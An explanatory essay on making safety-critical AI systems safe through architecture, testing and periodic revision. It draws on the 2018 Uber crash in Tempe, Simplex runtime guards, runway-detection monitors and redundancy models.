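# Architecture, Testing and Periodic Revision in Safety-Critical AI Systems

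## What makes an AI system safety-critical, and why it is said to need three activities

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems among its examples. Most of these systems predate the current wave of artificial intelligence, but engineers now build some of them with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One such component is a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. Safety engineers commonly hold that such a system needs an architecture that contains the errors of its learned components, tests that measure how often those errors occur, and periodic revision, in which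 engineers repeatedly check the system and its safety evidence after release and make changes where needed.

### A crash in Tempe and the vocabulary of failure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. It was moving at 39 mph when it struck her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The crash was therefore not purely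 a machine error, but the car's log is unusually complete and the standard terms are easy to apply to it.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it used data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to relabel her several times as "other", "vehicle" or "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting either that she was standing still or that she was moving with the traffic in the next lane. It placed her squarely in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. According to the NTSB, Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms.

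A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a car closing at 44 mph on a person whose path crosses its own. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines the other terms as engineers of dependable systems commonly use them. A *failure* is a departure from specified or expected behaviour, as when the car did not slow for someone in the road. A *fault* is the cause of a failure and may be an oversight in the design. The Tempe software had at least two faults. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded tracking history. A fault can lead to an *error*, which is an incorrect value in the system's internal state, such as the label "vehicle" on a pedestrian, and an error can lead to a failure. A system can sometimes catch and correct an error before it causes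 a failure. Standards do not agree on these terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses definitions from an international software vocabulary, in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Uber restricted its Tempe cars to premapped routes and speeds of 45 mph or less, and did not allow them on highways or in heavy rain or snow. It did not restrict driving in the dark. The crash happened within these limits.

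*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks that it meets its intended safety purpose in its real setting. The Tempe car could have passed verification and failed validation. It logged no sensor or system failure on the trip, and it withheld emergency braking as its designers had intended, so the problem was in the design.

Developers combine the results of both kinds of checking in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the car will not hit pedestrians. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car keeps a metre away from anyone on foot, and each rests on evidence such as test results. A careful safety case for the Tempe route would have needed a claim about people crossing mid-block, and anyone looking for evidence to support it would probably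 have found the gap.

### Four states and the routes between them

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as always being in one of four states: working, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. They sort safety engineering strategies by which transition between these states each one acts on.

Fault avoidance aims to keep the system in the working state through rigorous design and checking. Fault tolerance assumes that errors will arise and aims to return the system to the working state before they cause harm. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking might have done this, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for ranking competing commands. In simulations that Volvo ran afterwards, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations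 of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's product.

Failure management and resilience take over when fault tolerance is missing or does not work. Failure management moves the system from an error into a safe failure, as when a faulty train stops and staff take it out of service. Uber's design left little room for this because it ruled out emergency braking that could only make a collision less severe. A Waymo robotaxi did brake hard before it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that the child had minor injuries. The speeds were far lower than in Uber's Tempe crash, so the comparison shows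 a difference in design more than in safety.

Resilience is recovery from an unsafe failure after the loss has happened. A railway that revises its signalling after a crash is resilient. Uber also showed resilience after the death in Tempe. It changed its software to retain tracking history and to brake even when a collision was unavoidable, made Volvo's braking system available again, and put a second operator in the car.

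### How rare a failure has to be

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a society has to decide how much of it to tolerate. For airliners, the standard is that no catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, should be expected during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that working life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights averaging about 90 minutes each, and derive a maximum rate of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

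Driving is much more dangerous. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or 11 per billion. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 per 100 million for the first half of 2026. Comparing cars with aircraft requires converting miles to hours. At Bloomfield and Rushby's assumed average of 30 mph, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours. The 2025 rate is therefore one death in roughly 3 million hours of driving, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

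A driverless car with one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer than that, at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby round this to "around 10⁻⁷", which is about three times higher. Even a tenfold improvement might not satisfy the public. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it nowhere near enough because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would still be a disaster. If the public wants an improvement of a hundred or a thousand times, the car has to match or beat the airliner's figure. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the aviation target covers failures of the aircraft, while the road statistic covers deaths from every cause, including drunk driving. They still give a rough range for the driverless car's target, from one fatal failure in tens of millions of hours to one in billions.

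### Why studying the design works for an autopilot

No manufacturer could show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, because the test would take about a billion failure-free hours, or some 115,000 years. Conventional safety engineers reach such targets because they also understand the design in detail.

Engineers begin with hazard analysis, asking, for example, what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. They remove the cause of each hazard they find or add something to mitigate it. Then they repeat the analysis, because mitigations bring their own hazards. A fire suppression system, for example, can itself fail. From this analysis they derive safety requirements, such as the rule in civil aviation that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and validate them against the hazards they have found. They separate the critical parts of the system from the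 rest and keep those parts small, since complexity introduces faults and makes them harder to find.

Engineers must then verify that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the finished code fulfils the specification, and that any code no requirement called for, such as unused library functions, does no harm. If this succeeds, they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. That belief makes a feasible amount of testing far more informative than the same number of hours spent testing a system that nobody understands. Checking continues after release. Airlines report incidents, investigators study them, and the Federal Aviation Administration orders corrections across the fleet.

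Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They trace the accidents that did occur to problems in the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. So even conventional assurance is weakest where people have to anticipate the conditions a system will face, and learned components tend to be used in systems whose conditions are hardest to anticipate.

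### Why a trained network resists the same treatment

This kind of verification depends on a specification that engineers can read, but a learned component is specified only by a set of training examples. As the National Academies point out, nobody can collect data for every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading, so the specification is always incomplete. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their outputs, and they have no general way to guarantee it.

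One image classifier, built to tell bears from dogs, relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A code reviewer would not have found that rule, because it exists only as a pattern across the network's weights, which can number in the millions or billions. Mathematical methods can prove some narrow properties, such as that small enough changes to the pixels will not alter the output, but they do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, which cannot meet the safety targets on its own.

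The National Academies concluded that learned components "exhibit significant error rates", partly because sensors capture only some of the scene (a parked van hides whoever is behind it) and partly because the components are statistical by nature. They did not quantify these error rates. They also found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events.

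Bloomfield and Rushby infer that fault avoidance, the main strategy in conventional safety engineering, cannot be the main strategy for AI. They rely instead on fault tolerance, and above all on *guards*, components that check the AI's behaviour during operation and intervene when it is about to break a safety condition. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning and automated examination. The two approaches differ only in degree, because a driverless car's guard also has to perceive other road users and may need a learned component to do it, which would require some trust in trained networks. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees, which would restore fault avoidance if they succeeded, but call them speculative.

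### The argument in three premises

The case for combining architecture, testing and periodic revision can now be set out as follows.

1. Learned components will sometimes be wrong in ways that nobody can list in advance. If engineers had the list, they could work through it and remove the causes. Without it they need an architecture that responds to the dangerous situation whatever error produced it: a guard, together with a *fallback*, the simpler behaviour that takes over when the guard intervenes, such as a controlled stop.

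2. Tests cannot show that very rare failures are absent. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and none of the 37 crashes and incidents it had recorded in autonomous mode since September 2016 involved hitting a pedestrian. What tests can do is measure the more frequent events, such as how often a learned component misses a pedestrian or a guard fails to react, and that is the job the argument gives to testing.

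3. Engineers can check some of the assumptions behind their tests only when the system is in use. To estimate how well a car recognises unfamiliar objects, testers show it objects that were missing from its training data, and they assume that these resemble the surprises still to come. The National Academies note that nobody can test this assumption before deployment. Periodic revision is the answer here, because it compares the assumptions with what happens on the road and changes the system or its safety case when they do not hold.

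The architecture makes measurement necessary, because how much a guard reduces risk depends on how often the system needs it and how often it fails when needed. Without tests, both numbers are guesses. The limit on testing is an odd reason for more testing, since taken alone it is a reason to distrust test results.

A revision may also fail to fix the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a software update after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told Blad that the violations continued after the update. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. One violation in January had a cause that the car's software alone could not have fixed. According to Land Line's *Waymo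 investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker, who wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active.

The premises also apply more strongly to some systems than to others. A shuttle on its own isolated track, an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, meets few surprises and may not need learned perception, whereas a taxi in city traffic constantly meets new things. Even where all three premises hold, they show only that each activity is useful. A further argument is needed to show that revision would still be necessary with a very good guard, or that the guard would still be necessary with enough testing.

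## How guards and fallbacks stop a wrong AI output from causing harm

Engineers usually add guards and fallbacks through *runtime assurance*. A simple component that they can verify checks the output of a complex one that they cannot, and replaces any output that would be dangerous. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the architecture's logic and adapts it to driverless cars.

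### The Simplex cycle

Suppose a driverless car has a stalled van somewhere ahead. The AI proposes an action, such as holding 45 mph for the next half second. The guard predicts the car's resulting position and speed and checks whether that state lies inside the *safe region*. If it does, a switch passes the AI's action to the brakes, throttle and steering. If not, the switch passes on the fallback's action, which here is braking. The AI makes a new proposal on the next cycle, and it gets control back once its proposals pass the check again.

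The safe region contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the region at the next step, and therefore at every step after that. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car doing 45 mph ten metres behind the van has not hit anything, but it is outside the region because no brakes could stop it in time.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a system with a guard and a fallback always takes a safe action if three assumptions hold: the guard never approves an unsafe action, the system starts inside the safe region with a fallback that can keep it there, and conditions stay within the limits for which engineers verified the guard and the fallback. The proof does not depend on what the AI proposes, so under these assumptions a car whose AI chose actions at random would be safe, though useless. Most disagreements about guards are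 about whether the assumptions hold on a real road.

If the switch returns control to the AI as soon as one proposal passes, the car may lurch between the AI and the fallback at the edge of the safe region, so designers may want to require a margin first. This is hardly a concern in designs such as Perception Simplex, the system that Bansal and colleagues extend, where the only intervention is a full stop.

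### Acting while recovery is still possible

The Tempe crash shows how early a guard has to act. According to the NTSB, Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. From 44.7 mph, the Uber car's speed about three seconds before impact, it needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a guard bound by the same limits would have had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. Braking slightly after that point might still have given her time to get clear.

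Uber's rules for braking after the one-second pause made things worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the limits allowed. After the pause, the software braked hard only if the permitted braking would now be enough. If a real obstacle couldn't be avoided within the limits at first, it could rarely be avoided within them a second later, unless it had moved out of the way. The scheme made more sense with an attentive human operator, whom Uber treated as the main safeguard in an emergency.

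The earlier a guard intervenes, the more often it intervenes in situations that would have resolved themselves. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) limits this by waiting as long as it can. It protects against a human pilot's errors instead of an AI's, but it works in the same way. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines precise navigation, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant. The pilot can override it. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

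Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that its first save pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the counts may come from different times. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the survivors, a trainee from an allied air force who had lost consciousness under g-forces.

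These saves are good evidence that a guard can work in service, since an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. They do not give a failure rate, because that would also require a count of the times the system should have acted and did not. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such deaths, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. The system's task is also easy in one respect, because the ground does not move and is already mapped.

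### The numbers that decide how much a guard helps

A *demand* is an occasion on which the guard must act to prevent harm, and the *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the guard or its fallback fails when that happens. The basic formula is:

**accident rate = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand**

Suppose a driverless car must have no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal failures per hour, about a tenth of the US road death rate. Suppose, for illustration, that its AI creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours. The guard and fallback can then fail in at most 3 of every 100,000 such situations. If better training makes these situations ten times rarer, the guard and fallback can fail in 3 of every 10,000 and the rate of fatal failures stays the same.

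False alarms add a second term, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause an accident of its own:

**total accident rate = (rate of demands × probability of failure on demand) + (rate of false alarms × chance that a false alarm causes an accident)**

If the same guard brakes hard when there is no hazard once every 100 hours, and one in a million of those stops causes a fatal rear-end crash, false alarms alone add 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a third of the allowance.

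To use the formula, engineers have to measure the share of demands the guard misses, its false alarm rate, its reaction time, and how often the fallback, once triggered in time, brings the system to safety. Reaction time runs from when the danger becomes detectable to when the brakes take effect, and the slow cases matter more than the average. In one simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the lidar took a reading only twice a second, and a car at 45 mph travels about ten metres between readings. If *m* is the chance of a miss, *l* the chance that a detected danger gets too late a response, and *r* the chance that a timely recovery still fails, the probability of failure on demand is 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *l*)(1 − *r*). If each is 1 in 100,000, the guard just meets the target of 3 in 100,000.

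All these measurements must be made on the kinds of demand the AI actually places on the guard. A guard that performs well on clear days may perform much worse in the fog that caused the AI's error. An undetected fault can also leave the guard useless.

### What monitors for a landing aircraft achieved

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured misses and false alarms for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. They trained a small neural network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. By this rather strict standard, the network was wrong on about 20 percent of the images.

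They then added three monitors, each of which could reject an image or the network's answer to it. The first, an operating-conditions monitor, checked whether the aircraft was on a normal landing approach, based on its position and attitude. The second used only the image and rejected it if its brightness, saturation, edge content or entropy (roughly, how much varied detail it contains) was unusual compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced when its answers were correct. The results per 1,000 images were as follows.

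| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Network | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The three monitors mostly catch different errors, so together they catch nearly as many as their separate totals added up. But they still catch only about half of all errors, and they reject 39 percent of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 images, they reject 408 and catch 97 of the 202 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82. The network monitor does best by this comparison, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would. Among the answers that all three monitors let through, 18 percent are still wrong, compared with 20 percent with no monitors.

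This slightly understates the value of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach the system was designed for, even when the network's output is correct. The image monitor's results are also much better on images that the researchers deliberately degraded. With moderate or severe defocus blur, it let no errors through, but only because it rejected every image. With moderate blur that imitates frosted glass, it caught only 60 of 386 errors per 1,000 images.

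Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, whereas a real landing system could compare successive images. They tested detection without a fallback, so they did not measure reaction time or recovery. The study shows why an evaluation should count everything a monitor rejects, not only the errors it catches.

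### Guards that need no AI, and guards that do

A guard's reliability depends heavily on how it gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard *assured* when it uses no AI and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system gives the guard the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system turns the drone back at the boundary. The guard needs only the drone's position and motion, regardless of what the AI on board is doing or why. Designers can confine many robots to "virtual cages" in the same way.

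Civil aviation has a long-standing method for dividing verification work between a complex function and a simple monitor that checks it. As Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, the rigour of development is graded from level A, the strictest, to level E, and designers can develop the monitor to level A and the complex function to a lower level such as C. This protects against wrong outputs but treats loss of the function as the lesser problem, which is acceptable for a drone that can turn back without its AI. An aircraft that cannot land without its AI also needs a backup, which Fenn and colleagues suggest developing to level A as well. They note that the traditional backup design relies on the complex function to detect its own failure, and they found little evidence that learned components can do so.

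A car in traffic has no equivalent of the geofence. To decide whether an action is safe, its guard needs data on where other road users are and where they are going, and if a learned component supplies that data, the guard is *unassured*. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the *domain model*, which describes how things move, including braking distances and tyre friction, from the *local model*, which describes what is around the car right now. People can write down and check the domain model, but in most driverless cars the local model comes from AI perception. If the local model is wrong, the guard can misjudge whether an action is safe even when the domain model is correct.

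This is what would have happened in Tempe. Imagine that Uber had added a perfectly programmed guard that used the same local model as the rest of its software. The crash log shows what that guard would have had to work with:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Conflict with the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
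| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other | Still, or along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Only partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the guard would have found no conflict and approved the car's speed. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right, which would have been safe if she had been standing still. The conflict became clear at 1.2 seconds, about 0.9 seconds too late for permitted braking to stop the car. Uber's software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, which it never did. Bloomfield and Rushby call its method of combining the sensors particularly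 poor. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

A guard with its own sensors might have prevented the crash. Volvo's factory braking system was such a guard, and it did well in Volvo's own simulations of the crash.

### Which architectures can be assured

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. Their "backup guard" is conventionally engineered and has its own simple way of sensing danger, while their "action guard" checks the AI's planned actions against a local model built by AI perception.

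| Architecture | Can the whole system be assured? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and AI actions, with no guard | No |
| 2. As 1, with a backup guard | Yes |
| 3. As 1, with an action guard that shares the AI's local model | No |
| 4. As 1, with both an action guard and a backup guard | Yes |
| 5. As 3, but the action guard has its own local model from a second AI perception system | No |
| 6. As 3, but two different AI perception systems build one shared local model | Weakly |
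| 7. As 6, with a backup guard | Yes |
| 8. As 7, with several backup guards for different driving conditions | Yes |

Every architecture marked "yes" has a backup guard that does not depend on AI. The "yes" covers only the hazards that this guard can detect and handle, which may be all of them for a geofenced drone but only some for a car. Architecture 6 provides weak assurance, which depends on two different perception systems not making the same mistake at the same time, and nobody can confirm that the two systems are independent.

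Architectures 4 and 7 include an action guard, even though only the backup guard provides strong assurance, because the action guard reduces how often the backup guard has to act. Nuclear plants work this way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it drifts, and an assured shutdown system acts if both have failed. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so operators want them to be rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example for a car. The main AI identifies a cardboard box ahead and would drive over it. The backup guard can detect only that something is in the way and would brake hard. An action guard that had detected the unidentified object earlier could have changed lanes, and the backup guard would not have had to act.

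The eighth architecture aims to make the backup guard less crude by matching it to driving conditions. In slow traffic, forward radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, a better guard would look further ahead, using cameras and conventional image processing, and simply reduce speed. An assured detector would recognise the conditions and choose the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this detector might be simple enough to build without AI, but they present it as a proposal and report no tests.

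### Letting the guard use some of the AI's output

Perception Simplex is close to architecture 2. Its guard finds obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain. This sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The design's weakness is that it can be too cautious, because the guard cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in and may stop the car for something harmless beside the road.

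The Synergistic Simplex design adds two links between the guard and the AI. The first alerts the AI to an obstacle it has missed, so that it can plan again. The car follows the new plan if it passes the guard's check and brakes otherwise. The second link sends the guard the lane markings that the AI has detected. The guard then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

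Safety standards normally prohibit a guard from relying on unverified AI output. Bansal and colleagues argue that a guard can use such output if it neither affects nor depends on the AI function the guard checks. Lane detection meets this condition in their design, but a processing step that feeds the AI's obstacle detector would not, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the guard.

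The researchers tested the second link in CARLA, a driving simulator, by making the AI miss a parked obstacle. The unguarded AI and two guarded systems, Perception Simplex and the new design, each drove every scenario ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded AI crashed every time and the guarded systems never did. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no system crashed. The unguarded AI completed all 10 routes and the new design completed 7, but Perception Simplex completed only 1 because it kept stopping. The driving AI in CARLA could not accept instructions from the guard, so the researchers tested the first link with a different AI in another simulator, where the car found a way around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links together.

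The gain from 1 route to 7 is large, even with so few runs. But the conditions were easy, with clear daylight, no traffic, working sensors and correct lane detection. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary, or at least not moving towards the car's path. It therefore doesn't cover someone walking across a road, as in Tempe, and Bansal and colleagues say crossing traffic remains an open problem.

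The assumption about lanes deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the paper. Suppose the AI both misjudges the lanes and misses an obstacle. Let *a* be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, *b* the chance that the missed obstacle does, and *c* the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. The paper's formulas then give these accident probabilities:

- Perception Simplex: *a*
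- Synergistic Simplex: *a* + *bc*(1 − *a*)
- AI without a guard: *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

If a lane error always misleads the guard, *c* is 1 and the new design is no safer in this situation than an AI with no guard. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. The size of that risk depends on how often the two errors happen together. In their CARLA tests, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so the errors could well be correlated even though neither output feeds into the other.

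### Simple guards or better-trained AI

In the dispute between the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives, the argument for simple guards starts from the difficulty of verifying large neural networks. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components. A safety case that depends on a component's reliability is weak if nobody can measure that reliability, even if the component works well.

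Supporters of better-trained AI can argue that simple guards miss too much. Automatic emergency braking responds mainly to collisions straight ahead, but there are many other types of crash. One US government study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association found that existing braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Some harms involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Learned perception can detect more kinds of danger, and do so earlier, which allows a gentler response. A simple guard can even make the AI drive worse, because the AI has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard.

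Several research groups want to adapt conventional assurance to learned components. They would identify hazards, write requirements, collect enough good training data to cover both, and train the network with well-established tools. Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue from a dependability perspective, call this good practice but do not think it provides assurance. Training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them, which casts doubt on their quality. Even a proof that small changes to the input never alter the output would not be enough, because a network can consistently mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle.

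They also report a counter-argument for simple guards. Countless situations can lead to a crash, but in the last second there are only a few possible responses, essentially braking or swerving. A guard that reliably picks the right response may not need to interpret the situation. This is plausible for an obstacle straight ahead, but less so at a busy intersection, where the guard would have to identify what the vehicle was swerving into.

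Whether to use a simple guard depends on the hazard. If conventional instruments can measure the danger, as they can for a drone's position or a fighter's height above mapped terrain, the case for a simple guard is very strong. If recognising the danger requires judging what people are doing, a simple guard will miss some of it, and the system has to rely partly on learned perception. City driving involves both kinds of hazard, so its designers have to decide how much the safety case should rely on the AI.

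### Why a good guard does not make testing the AI unnecessary

For some hazards, the safety claim can depend on the guard alone, without any tests of the AI. If engineers have very good reason to think that a drone's geofence guard contains no faults, the guard's probability of failure on demand is close to zero, and it hardly matters how often the drone heads for the boundary. They would still test the AI to find out whether the drone is useful.

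Most guards fail often enough that the accident rate depends as much on how often the AI needs the guard as on how reliable the guard is. If a guard fails once in 10,000 demands, the accident rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour with an AI that needs it once in 10,000 hours, but 10⁻⁵ per hour with an AI that needs it once in ten hours. If the second AI were driving a car and each of those accidents killed someone, the car would be about thirty times as deadly as ordinary US driving. Only testing or experience with a particular AI can show how often it will need the guard.

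Testing the AI also shows what kinds of mistakes it makes, so engineers know which situations to use when testing the guard. For example, a guard may have passed thousands of tests with parked cars but none with cyclists at dusk, even if that is where the AI fails. Testing the AI can reveal dangerous behaviour that the guard was never designed to catch, such as blocking an ambulance.

Frequent interventions also give a company a reason to make the guard less sensitive, because passengers dislike emergency stops and the traffic behind may not react in time. Uber had a similar motive for its one-second pause. Keeping the guard strict is easier when the AI rarely triggers it.

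## What redundancy adds when channels fail together

With *redundancy*, engineers give several components the same job so that the system can survive the failure of one, whereas a guard checks another component's work. Each complete path from input to output is a *channel*. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Experiments on both conventional software and neural networks have found that channels don't fail independently.

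### Duplication, voting and diversity

The simplest form of redundancy is duplication, in which two channels do the same task and the system compares their outputs. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, so duplication suits systems that can safely stop or hand over control. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow a safe landing. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when two programs disagree.

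With three channels, a voter can output whatever answer at least two of them share. The system then keeps working when one channel is faulty, which matters for functions that an aircraft must have in flight.

Engineers first used both methods for hardware, where identical parts usually wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and three copies of one neural network produce the same answer when given the same image. If the network has learned to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, all three copies will make that mistake. The copies still protect against a broken processor, but not against errors the network has learned.

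To catch learned errors, the channels have to differ in some way, which engineers call *diversity*.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical channels | A hardware fault in one channel | Any design fault or learned error, since all channels share it |
| Different sensors | The physical limits of one sensor, such as a camera blinded by the sun | People hidden from every sensor, or faults in software that all the sensors feed |
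| Different training data | Gaps or wrong labels in one data set | Situations that are rare in every data set |
| Different methods | Mistakes peculiar to one network or algorithm | A requirement that every team misread, or a situation that is hard for any method |

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several channels fail together for the same reason. Sometimes the reason is a shared part. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings, points to software that freezes or delays the data before the car combines its sensor readings. Engineers can look for shared parts and separate them. Channels that share no parts but are more likely to fail in the same situations are much harder to deal with.

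### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a simple model. The model can cover every program that programmers might write for a given specification, or every network that a team might train for a given task. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of these versions that fail on it. θ is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

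If engineers pick one version at random, its expected failure probability *p* is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. If they pick two versions separately, the chance that both fail on input *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

**P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ**

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two versions gives *p*², which leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. Multiplication therefore underestimates how often the versions fail together unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. This is true even if the developers of the two versions had no contact with each other.

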